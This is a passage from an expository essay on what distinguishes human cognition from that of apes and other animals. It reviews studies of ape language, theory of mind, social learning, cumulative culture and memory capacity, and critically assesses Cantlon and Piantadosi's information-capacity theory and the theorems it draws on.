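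Robert Truswell (2017) found an exception in the same records. When a request named two objects joined by "and", such as a ball and a cup, Kanzi responded correctly 22% of the time and the girl 68%. He often acted on just one of the objects. Truswell argued that Kanzi did not combine the two nouns into a single phrase, as Merge would.

Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that Kanzi might instead have lacked the capacity to handle all the parts of such a phrase, whether or not he had any grammar. That is possible, but the number of objects cannot be the whole problem, because he coped with many other requests that named two objects, such as putting a ball in a cup. The records include only 18 requests of the difficult kind, too few to settle the matter.

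Kanzi's utterances were much simpler than the ones he understood. In one large sample, only about one in ten combined two or more symbols or gestures. He had learned that symbols have meanings and that order can matter, which is more than many sceptics expected. But nobody has recorded an ape regularly building phrases and then using them as parts of longer ones, as children do within their first few years.

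### Call combinations in wild bonobos

Apes might combine meanings more readily in their own calls than in a system that humans designed. In a 2025 study, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 recordings of calls and call combinations from 30 adult bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each recording, Berthet noted more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. The researchers then placed the calls on a kind of map, with calls from similar situations close together, and used it to compare the meaning of each combination with the meanings of its parts.

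Four call combinations had meanings that seemed to come from their parts. In one, the meanings added up, as in "tall cook", someone who is tall and is a cook. In the other three, one call modified the other, as "bad" does in "bad cook". A bad cook need not be a bad person, so "bad" changes the meaning of "cook" instead of adding a separate fact. Researchers had previously found only the first, simpler kind in animals.

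The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the meanings from the situations in which bonobos called. They did not play the combinations back to other bonobos to test whether listeners understood them the same way. The study also dealt with pairs of calls. An open-ended system would require a bonobo to treat a pair as a unit and combine it with another call, which nobody has shown that any bonobo does. Still, an ancestor that combined calls in pairs would have been at one of the halfway stages that the single-mutation account rules out.

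## Social learning, understanding others and cumulative culture

Children learn language from the people around them, along with how to count, use tools and behave. Some researchers therefore think that humans differ from apes mainly in how they learn from one another, and that most of the other differences follow from this one.

### Shared intentions and shared knowledge

When two people carry a table through a doorway, each knows what the other is trying to do and adjusts to it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this shared intentionality, the ability and desire to pursue a goal with someone else. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues proposed in *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005) that shared intentionality is the crucial difference between human cognition and that of other species.

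Laland and Seed report that infants point things out to other people from about twelve months, even when they gain nothing by it. When two five-year-olds have to work together to get rewards, they keep going until both have one, whereas apes stop once they have their own.

Tomasello dates the change to about 400,000 years ago, when *Homo heidelbergensis* supposedly came to depend on large animals that nobody could hunt alone. People then had reason to prefer partners who communicated well and shared the meat. Most of the growth in hominin brains had already happened by then, so on this account the decisive change was not mainly in brain size. But the date is a conjecture, because fossils and tools are not direct evidence of what people intended.

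Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, argue that the ability is older and the gap between humans and other apes narrower. Some apes do point, especially those that grew up among humans, and chimpanzees give more alarm calls about a threat when their companions don't know about it. They also cite a comparison of how human and chimpanzee infants share attention with others, in three settings for each species. The two species overlapped, and some human infants did not meet the standard psychologists had derived from Western children. Sauciuc and Persson claim only that the difference is relative, not that apes cooperate as well as humans.

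The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on what communities know. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* describes his favourite evidence, European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. They often could not find food or make suitable clothes where local people had lived comfortably for thousands of years. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the local people but lacked their inherited knowledge. Henrich thinks the human brain tripled in size because people needed to acquire and store such knowledge, which would make the large brain partly a result of culture.

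### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes on every kind of problem, whereas a special human talent for learning from others should put children ahead on social problems first. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and none of the participants had seen the tests before.

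| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. But each average depends heavily on a single task. In one physical task, participants had one chance to reach a reward with a stick, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. The children did better on all three of the other causality tasks. Without the stick task, the children's physical average would be about 73% and the chimpanzees' 67%. The social-learning score comes from just three trials, in which participants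 could copy a solution they had watched. Without those trials, the children's lead on social tasks would shrink from 38 points to 20. Their lead would still be larger on social tasks than on physical ones, but the difference would be much smaller.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that children may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees they tested were ten years old on average. Children soon overtake apes on physical problems too, so the results show that the social advantage appears early, but not that it produces the later advantages.

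As in other such comparisons, the apes may have done worse because their testers were human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no significant difference between human and ape partners. They also measured how readily each participant approached unfamiliar people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and the bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so fear of the experimenter is an unlikely explanation. But a human's gaze or gesture may still mean less to an ape than to a child, who has spent two years around people who use them.

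Vanessa Schmitt and two colleagues (2012) later gave the battery to 18 baboons and long-tailed macaques. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most tasks, and chimpanzees did not outperform the macaques on any social task. Chimpanzees have more than twice as many cortical neurons as baboons, so either the extra neurons make little difference to these abilities or the battery poorly detects differences between nonhuman species. Schmitt and her colleagues take the second possibility seriously, because the original researchers chose the tasks with human skills in mind.

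### What apes understand about other minds

Apes understand a good deal about each other. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* lists evidence that they can tell deliberate actions from accidents and work out what others can see and which foods they like. But for decades they failed tests of whether they understand that someone else can be wrong. In the standard test for children, a person puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child must predict where the first person will look for it. Most children get this right only after the age of four.

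In 2016, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tried a false-belief test that required apes only to watch (*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*). In one film, a man saw a King Kong character hide in one of two haystacks. King Kong then moved to the other haystack and later ran off, and the man missed at least the last of these events. As the man came back to search, an eye-tracker recorded which haystack the ape looked at first. Of the 30 apes that looked at either, 20 looked first at the one where the man wrongly believed King Kong to be. In a second film, about a stolen stone in a box, 17 of 22 looked first where the man wrongly believed the stone to be. The first result could easily be luck, but the second is unlikely to be, and the two combined are even less likely to be.

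The apes could have used a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A later experiment by some of the same researchers made this explanation less convincing. They let apes handle a new barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, half the apes found that it was solid and half found that they could see through it. The apes then watched a film in which a man went behind the barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had handled the solid barrier expected him to search in the wrong place, so they must have used their own experience to judge what he could see.

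The human result that inspired these experiments has since failed to replicate. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films. The children did not reliably look ahead to where the person would search, even when she knew where the object was. This doesn't refute the ape results, since the apes saw different films and did look ahead, but psychologists can no longer say that apes match human infants on this test.

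Apes also distinguished true from false beliefs in the helping task, where they had to act. A person tried to open an empty box, and the ape could open that box or another one that held an object. Apes were more likely to open the box with the object if the person had not seen it being moved there.

Communication is a harder test because the ape has to use what it knows about its partner. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025), three bonobos watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second person, the bonobo's partner, sat behind a barrier that sometimes had a window. The partner then waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was, before choosing a cup. When the partner had not been able to see the food being hidden, the bonobos pointed sooner, and their odds of pointing were about three and a half times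 as high.

*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) suggests that the bonobos had learned when pointing helps. In earlier trials, a partner who had seen the food always revealed it, so pointing was unnecessary. A partner who had not seen it would find it only one time in three without help. In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) argue that the bonobos might have pointed without any view about what their partner knew, just as a prisoner might bang on the window and point a passing stranger to the key outside without any idea what the stranger knows. Royka and Santos propose testing whether apes are surprised when someone who should not know where food is hidden finds it on the first try among 50 hiding places.

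In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) accept that their experiment alone cannot rule this out. But on any of these readings, the bonobos gave information when their partner needed it and often kept still when he did not. However, they did so to get food, and the experiment tested three bonobos used to working with people, so it cannot show how common the ability is.

One of them, the language-trained bonobo Kanzi, also took part in an experiment on pretending. Bastos and Krupenye published it after his death in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026). An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have "juice" in it 68% of the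 time, though he got no reward for being right. When he could choose between pretend and real juice, he chose the real juice 78% of the time, so he was not simply confusing the two. He was also right 69% of the time with an imaginary grape.

The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez offered a simpler explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi may have thought that if either cup held something he couldn't see, it must be the one nobody had tipped out. The test with real juice does not rule this out, and the grape test followed the same procedure as the first test. Kanzi also followed only a game a human had started, whereas two-year-olds invent their own.

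These experiments make it unlikely that apes lack theory of mind altogether, but apes have not shown a habit of using it to teach. Laland and Seed note that some ants and meerkats teach, if teaching is defined by its results, but only humans depend heavily on it.

### Why faithful copying matters

Teaching and imitation matter to cumulative culture because they preserve techniques long enough for someone to improve them. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchins a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. Several children in most groups reached the last stage, but only one of 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins did. The children who did best had received the most instruction and had imitated the most. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the third stage may just have required more information processing than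 the chimpanzees and capuchins could manage.

Simple arithmetic shows how much copying can matter. Suppose that each person who knows a technique passes it on to one pupil, who learns it properly with probability *p*. The chance that it survives *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, and its average life is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

Suppose also that at each step there is a 3% chance that someone develops a further technique from it. The 3% is invented to illustrate what happens when improvements are rare.

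| Chance that a copy succeeds | Average life in steps | Chance of lasting 50 steps | New techniques from each old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 61% | 3 |

Raising the success rate of copying from 0.95 to 0.99 is an increase of only about 4%, but it cuts failures from five in a hundred to one, so a technique lasts five times as long. The last column works like the reproduction number of a chain reaction. Techniques multiply when it is above 1. When it is below 1, they disappear faster than they lead to new ones, and only inventions made from scratch keep the culture going. With these figures it reaches 1 at *p* = 0.97, so a slight improvement in copying could push a culture past the threshold without any new kind of thinking.

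Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland (2012) used a fuller model, in which people could invent techniques from scratch, modify them, combine them or lose them. Small changes in how faithfully people copied had the greatest effect on whether culture accumulated. Combining existing techniques mattered less, and inventing new ones from scratch hardly mattered. This result comes from a model and doesn't explain why humans copy so well. Laland and Seed point to imitation, teaching and language. Chimpanzees tend to leave out the pointless actions that young children copy, such as tapping a box before opening it. Copying these actions is a good policy for a learner who cannot tell which steps matter.

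Traditions are less fragile than the arithmetic above implies, because it assumes only one pupil at a time for each technique. If three pupils learn independently and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. More learners can therefore make up for worse copying.

### Does a larger population know more?

Henrich developed this idea in a 2004 model. Everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount *a*, but their results vary, and a few lucky or inventive learners do better than their model. The size of this variation is *b*. The average skill then changes in each generation by

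−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

A larger population has more learners, so the best of them is likely to be more skilled, and the next generation copies that person. Average skill rises only if the population size, *N*, is greater than e to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577). This critical population is about 620 if *a* is seven times *b*, about 1,670 if it is eight times, and about 4,550 if it is nine times. So a slightly harder skill needs a much larger population to sustain it.

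Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their tools were among the simplest on record. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but later Tasmanians did neither. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

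Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the types of fishing and shellfishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations tended to have more. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The pattern is loose, since Yap had more than twice as many types as the Trobriand Islands with a little over half the people. Better fishing gear might also have allowed populations to grow. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) avoided that problem by putting people into groups of two to sixteen to play a computer game about making tools. The larger groups lost less of what they had been shown and improved it more often.

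Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that Henrich's model works only under implausible conditions, because it assumes that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person in the population. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, so population size has much less effect. They also pointed out that among hunter-gatherers, the complexity of tools depends more on the environment than on the number of people. Where finding food is riskier, people make more elaborate tools. On this view, the Tasmanians may have given up techniques that were no longer useful enough to justify the effort.

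Henrich and several colleagues replied that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges knowledge, which can be far larger than one group. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count the contacts of people who lived thousands of years ago. The experiments and the island data support some effect of population size, but they do not show that it explains the major changes in the archaeological record.

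### Skills that no individual invents

Cumulative culture eventually produces skills that nobody could invent alone, and many researchers thought that only humans could learn such skills. Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on this.

Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box containing sugar water. To open it, a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Bees from three colonies had access to the box for 12 or 24 days, and none opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first push as well. But five of fifteen untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator without getting a reward for the first step.

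Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues studied 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. None did so in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill, mostly after watching a chimpanzee that already had it.

Bees and chimpanzees can therefore learn socially what they fail to discover alone. But humans designed both skills and taught them to the first animals, so neither experiment shows a group of animals building up such a skill through its own improvements. Pigeons provide some evidence of this kind of group improvement. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro (2017) flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. Over five such generations, the routes home became more direct,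 although this improvement has to stop once a route is straight.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that the main difference between human and animal culture is that human culture can keep developing indefinitely. They accept that animal cultures can accumulate changes and that animals can pass on information very faithfully. Chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire, for instance, were cracking nuts with stones about 4,300 years ago and still do. If poor copying were all that held chimpanzees back, this tradition should have had time to develop further. Morgan and Feldman suggest that humans can always add more to their culture because they can imagine long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals.

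This fits the puzzle-box results and resembles the recursion proposed for language. But open-endedness is hard to recognise from outside. Hominin stone tools stayed simple for more than a million years, and an observer during that time might have concluded that their makers had also reached a limit. Either the ability evolved later or it was present for a long time without showing in the tools.

### Traits that reinforce one another

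Laland and Seed doubt that any single ability explains the difference between humans and other animals. Whenever researchers have proposed one, they have later found at least part of it in another species. Laland and Seed think that humans are unusually good at many things, and that each ability improves the others. For example, two-year-olds quickly learn to use tools by watching people, but children usually fail to make a hook from a piece of wire without help until they are about eight, though a New Caledonian crow has done it. Humans' apparent talent for tools therefore depends largely on their talent for learning from others, which language makes more powerful.

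They describe a similar feedback in evolution. Hominins who learned well from others could get rich but hard-to-obtain foods, such as meat. This diet could support a larger brain, which made them better learners. A longer life also became more valuable, because it gave them more time to use skills that took years to master. If so, brain size and culture grew together, and there may be no simple answer to which of them produced the human mind. Such feedback could also turn modest initial differences into very large ones.

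This theory makes predictions about development, although any theory in which everything affects everything else risks explaining any result. If language helps people understand other minds, those who grow up with a limited language should find it harder to recognize false beliefs in others, whatever their age. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested this in Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools first brought them together in the late 1970s. The first signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing, and most did badly on a picture-based test of false beliefs. Younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language, did much better. Two years later the older group had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their scores had improved.

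## General information capacity as the explanation

Laland and Seed think that many traits made humans unusual by strengthening one another, while Cantlon and Piantadosi think a single change was enough. They argue that humans evolved a greater information capacity, so that a human mind can hold, process and pass between its parts more information in a given time than an ape's mind can. In their view, this led to language, mathematics, complex tools and theory of mind. Their theory suits the argument about AI better than most, because it holds that evolution gave humans abilities apes lack mainly by enlarging something apes already had.

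### One change instead of many

Cantlon and Piantadosi call the rival theories "silver bullets" because each explains the human mind by one special ability, such as grammar or relational reasoning. They cannot all be right, since each relies on a different ability. A special talent for grammar would not explain why humans are also better with tools. A theorist could propose a separate adaptation for everything humans do well, but could then extend the list to fit any finding.

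They mainly object that these theories ignore general differences in memory and learning. Humans outperform other primates even on tasks that involve no grammar or social understanding, such as remembering pictures. If a chimpanzee learns more slowly than a person and forgets sooner, it will do worse on almost any test, including tests of grammar or analogy. A researcher who finds such a gap therefore has to allow for the general difference before attributing the gap to a missing special ability.

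The proposed biological cause is a larger number of neurons in the cortex, produced over a longer period before birth. Improving one part of the brain would not have been enough, because better social reasoning, for example, would help little if its conclusions could not reach the systems for memory and inference. Culture still matters on this theory, because a child with more capacity can learn more from other people. Some of what the child learns then saves capacity. For example, a child who knows the word "aunt" does not have to think of a parent's sister each time.

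The theory makes three predictions:

- Other species should have some success at tasks that supposedly only humans can do.
- Species should differ measurably on simple tests of learning and memory.
- Small increases in capacity should sometimes produce abilities that were absent before.

The first prediction has held up fairly well, since crows have passed relational match-to-sample tests and apes seem to track false beliefs. But anyone who thinks human abilities evolved gradually would also expect partial success in other animals, so the case for this theory depends on the other two predictions.

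### Learning and memory across species

In the odd-one-out task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the one that differs from the other two. Cantlon and Piantadosi give these figures for how long different species take to learn the rule.

| Group | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
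| Cats and raccoons | Still at chance after 4,800 |

The younger children needed about one-eleventh as many trials as the chimpanzees. The objects are arbitrary, so it is hard to see how an adaptation for grammar or social life would help. However, the figures for children come from a separate study, and children may work out sooner what an experimenter wants. The gap between chimpanzees and monkeys is also surprisingly small, at a factor of 1.6. Chimpanzees exceed baboons in cortical neurons by about the same factor as humans exceed chimpanzees, so the number of neurons alone does not explain why the children were so far ahead.

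Species can also differ in what they learn. In reversal learning, an animal learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches the food's location. Apes learn a general rule of switching when the food moves. Prosimians, the group of primates that includes lemurs, learn each reversal as if it were a new problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi see this as a case of lower capacity leading to a different kind of solution. But they also report that lemurs learn quickly in a similar task with new objects in each problem and no reversals, so a single learning rate does not describe lemurs well.

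The difference is more striking in memory for pictures. People can remember more than 2,500 new pictures after a five-hour experiment. Pigeons took 700 sessions to learn 1,000 pictures, and baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons.

These experiments probably exaggerate the gap. The people only had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In Joël Fagot and Robert Cook's (2006) animal experiment, the pigeons and baboons had to learn whether each picture called for a left or right response. The baboons also had not reached their limit when the study ended. The pigeons had reached theirs, so comparing the two species gives better evidence of a difference in capacity.

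Short-term memory differs too. When tested on whether an item appeared in a series they have just seen, pigeons forget about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as humans. When they had to reproduce a series of locations, baboons did better than chance only with three or four locations, while humans managed six. In the card game where players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs, chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, compared with twelve for humans.

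### Ayumu and the numerals

The best-known evidence against a general human advantage comes from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Japan that beat unpractised university students in a memory task Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007. Numerals between 1 and 9 appear in random places on a touchscreen. White squares then cover them, sometimes after only 210 milliseconds, and the participant has to touch the squares in numerical order. With five numerals at that speed, Ayumu was right about 79% of the time, and none of the nine humans came close. According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better immediate memory for detail than human adults.

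Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave the practice that the students had lacked to two people, who became as accurate as Ayumu. Those comparisons used five numerals, and chimpanzees reportedly get about 80% right even with eight. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the task online, where about 170 people completed about 16,500 trials. Dozens of players came close to Ayumu's score with five numerals, but with nine, the best player succeeded on only 18% of 174 trials. The online version was easier in one respect, because the numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. Roberts and Quillinan conclude that chimpanzees are still better, but half of their players did 24 trials or fewer, and those players had far less practice than Ayumu.

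A small chimpanzee advantage in this task would not refute the theory, because Cantlon and Piantadosi allow that capacity may vary with the kind of information. But if capacity varies a lot, the idea of one general capacity makes less sense.

Researchers also disagree about chimpanzees' working memory, or how much information they can keep in mind while using it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts the chimpanzee limit at two items, give or take one, compared with about seven for adult humans. But researchers who tested chimpanzees on a task requiring constant updating compared them to seven-year-old children in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. The best of these chimpanzees kept track of at least four items, and one kept track of more than seven. Estimates of a species' capacity evidently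 depend a good deal on the task.

### Memory for order

A narrower theory is that animals lack an accurate memory for the order of events. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals had to tell short sequences apart. In one, pigeons learned to distinguish a light of one colour followed by another (AB) from the sequences BA, AA and BB. They were 85% correct after about 1,000 trials with each sequence, while people given the same task passed 95% within 25.

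Ghirlanda and colleagues think that each stimulus leaves a trace in an animal's memory, which grows while the stimulus is present and fades afterwards. The strength of the trace, *m*, changes at the rate

*r*₁(1 − *m*) while the stimulus is present, and −*r*₂*m* while it is absent

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ set how quickly traces build up and fade. At the end of a sequence, the animal has one trace strength for A and one for B but no record of which came first. It can still tell AB from BA to some extent, because the later stimulus has the stronger trace.

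Suppose a trace closes half of its remaining gap to 1 each time its stimulus appears, and falls to a fifth of its strength each time the other stimulus appears. After the sequence AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.5 and then fallen to 0.1, while the trace of B is 0.5. The distance between two sequences is the straight-line distance between their pairs of trace strengths, and sequences that are closer together should be harder to tell apart.

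| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BA | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.82 |

The model therefore predicts that an animal trained on AB will confuse it most with BB and least with AA, and experiments show this. Someone who remembered the order accurately would have no special difficulty with BB. The model also explains why pigeons could learn to tell BAB from AAA in about 300 trials but hardly improved at telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000. BAB and AAB differ only in the first stimulus, and its trace has mostly faded by the end of the sequence. Across 68 sets of results, the predictions were wrong by 5.9% on average. This is a good fit, although the researchers chose the rates separately for each experiment.

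In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) gave apes such a test for the first time, using four bonobos. After more than 2,000 trials each, the bonobos could not distinguish AB from the other sequences. Human students learned to do so in about 22 trials. Ayumu's success does not contradict this result, because all the numerals in his task appeared at once.

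Both theories explain human abilities by a basic difference in memory, but they predict different patterns. If general capacity explains the difference, monkeys should learn sequences faster than pigeons, and apes faster than monkeys. If only humans have an accurate memory for order, all other animals should struggle in much the same way. Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference between species in how fast they learned, which favours the second theory. But they compared such varied experiments that they could easily have missed a real difference.

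Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that animals do badly on sequence tasks partly because the sequences mean nothing to them. In their task, an experimenter drops two things into an opaque tube above a box. If a ball of paper goes in first, it blocks the tube, and a reward that follows stays within reach. If the reward goes in first, it falls into the box and is lost. The participant then chooses between the tube and a smaller reward that is always available. In a second version, the same sequence leads to a reward from a separate box, so the order no longer has an obvious causal role.

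Children chose correctly 78% of the time in the causal version and 52% in the version without the causal link, where guessing would give 50%. Adults scored 81% and 69%. Children did worse without the causal link until age 11, when they did equally well in both versions. Three chimpanzees completed 300 trials of the causal version without passing, though one of them passed after 324. No chimpanzee completed the version without the causal link, so the experiment does not show whether the link helped them.

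In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply that even with help the chimpanzees learned far more slowly than humans. This is true, but the children's scores show that a participant who can remember two events in order may still fail such a task. Lind and colleagues suggest a better test, comparing how hard animals find it to tell AB from A, from BA and from B. If animals rely on fading memory traces, the three problems should get harder in that order, but if they remember the order of events accurately, the problems should be about equally hard.

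### Why four items might matter

The third prediction, that more capacity can bring new abilities, matters most for comparisons with AI. Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate it with the sequence ABAB. A learner that can hold only three items sees ABA, which doesn't show that the pair AB repeats. With room for a fourth item, the learner can replace the sequence with the rule "AB, twice" and apply the same rule to other pairs.

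They also tested the idea with a computer program that looks for the shortest rule behind a sequence. It builds rules from a few operations, such as joining two items, repeating and reversing. For ABBABBABB, it can join B to B, put A in front and repeat the result three times. When no rule is shorter than the sequence, the learner can only memorise the sequence and has no basis for continuing it. The program generally found no shorter rule until it could hold more than four or five items.

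This shows that a learner can miss a pattern simply because it remembers too little. But a learner limited to three items can find more than the example suggests. Suppose it hears ABABAB and remembers only the latest three items. It holds ABA, then BAB, then ABA again, and each time the third item matches the first. From this it could learn that every item is the same as the one two places earlier, which is enough to continue ABAB, CDCD or any other repeating pair. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* describes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned patterns of just three syllables, such as XYX, and recognised them in new syllables.

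Mirror patterns support the argument better. The last item matches the first, which is three places back in ABBA and five places back in ABCCBA. A learner that relies on comparing items needs more memory as these patterns get longer, and nested sentences require memory in a similar way.

The program's result also depends on which operations it starts with. If it had a single operation for repeating a pair, it could describe ABAB more briefly. This choice makes little difference for very long sequences, but with four or five items it may determine whether a shorter rule exists.

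Child development provides some evidence of a general limit. The speeds of mental addition, mental rotation, memory search and simple movements all increase along a similar curve as children grow up. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that between three and five, children gain enough capacity to represent rules that link four things, as analogies do. However, they also cite a scheme in which children handle relations among three things at five and among four only at eleven. These ages are hard to reconcile with their claim that the crucial change happens before five.

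They also report that children's ability to combine relations explains 80% of the age-related differences in false-belief scores between ages three and five. The theory predicts this, but growing knowledge of language could improve both skills.

### What the theorems prove

Cantlon and Piantadosi support the third prediction with two mathematical results about computers. The first concerns regular patterns, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise at any length. Repetitions of AB are regular, because the machine only has to store which letter came last. A run of As followed by an equal number of Bs is not regular, because the machine has to store the number of As, which has no upper limit. Human grammar seems to involve non-regular patterns.

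By this theorem, a machine can recognise only regular patterns if its working memory, which excludes the input itself, grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. In base 2, log log *n* is 2 for an input of 16 symbols, 3 for 256 symbols and only 5 for about 4.3 billion. Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore see a threshold at which a little more memory allows a new kind of computation.

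But the theorem is about how fast memory grows with the length of the input, and a brain does not grow when a sentence gets longer. Any fixed memory, however large, eventually falls below log log *n* as the input length *n* grows. If we treat brains as machines with finite memories, human and chimpanzee brains both fall below this threshold and can recognise only regular patterns.

The second result, the space hierarchy theorem, has the same limitation. It shows that machines whose memory grows faster with input length can solve problems that machines with slower-growing memory cannot. In the standard version of the theorem, doubling the memory is not enough, because a machine can store twice as much in each memory cell by using a larger set of symbols. But Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human information capacity.

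Linguists often describe grammar as unlimited even though nobody could understand a million-word sentence. One could similarly defend using these theorems by asking what rules a mind would follow with unlimited memory, but we would then have to assume unlimited memory for the ape too, and the comparison would no longer be about capacity.

More memory still helps a finite machine. To check that a run of As and a run of Bs are equally long, the machine needs a different memory state for each possible number of As. Three bits have eight states, enough for 0 to 7 As. Four bits are enough for up to 15, and ten bits for up to 1,023. Each added bit doubles the range, so a small increase in memory can greatly extend what a machine can do, but no added bit gives it a new kind of ability.

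The theorems apply more naturally to a person with pen and paper, who can add pages as a problem gets longer. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard writing as a way to increase capacity. But on this view, people gained the expandable memory that the theorems require through a late invention, not through a larger brain.

The way a memory is organised can matter as much as its size. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that a second tape adds nothing to what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. This is not true of some simpler machines, which can store information only in a stack, where the last item in is the first one out. A machine with one stack can match nested brackets, but even with unlimited room it cannot check whether a series of any length repeats in the same order. Adding a second stack lets it compute anything that a Turing machine can.

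In *Toward the quantification of cognition*, Granger (2020) argues that human cognition corresponds to a machine with nested stacks, while other animals have at most the equivalent of one simple stack. Granger thinks the ordinary growth of a mammal's brain could have produced this difference. Even so, the decisive change would be in how the brain uses its memory, which more capacity alone would not guarantee.

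### Measuring capacity and testing the theory

Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that information capacity is hard to measure directly. They suggest timing simple choices, recording how fast animals learn and how many errors they still make after long training, or testing how well they predict the next item in a sequence. But performance on each of these tasks also depends on motivation and strategy. The reasoning could also become circular. If researchers infer from chimpanzees' slow learning that they have a low capacity, they cannot then use the low capacity to explain the slow learning. They need to measure capacity on one set of tasks and use it to predict results on another.

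The measured difference between humans and other primates has so far varied by task. Young children learned the odd-one-out rule about eleven times as fast as chimpanzees, humans forget at about a third the rate of monkeys, and by one estimate human long-term memory is 50 times that of baboons. The same difference in capacity could affect these tasks by different amounts, but nobody has shown how.

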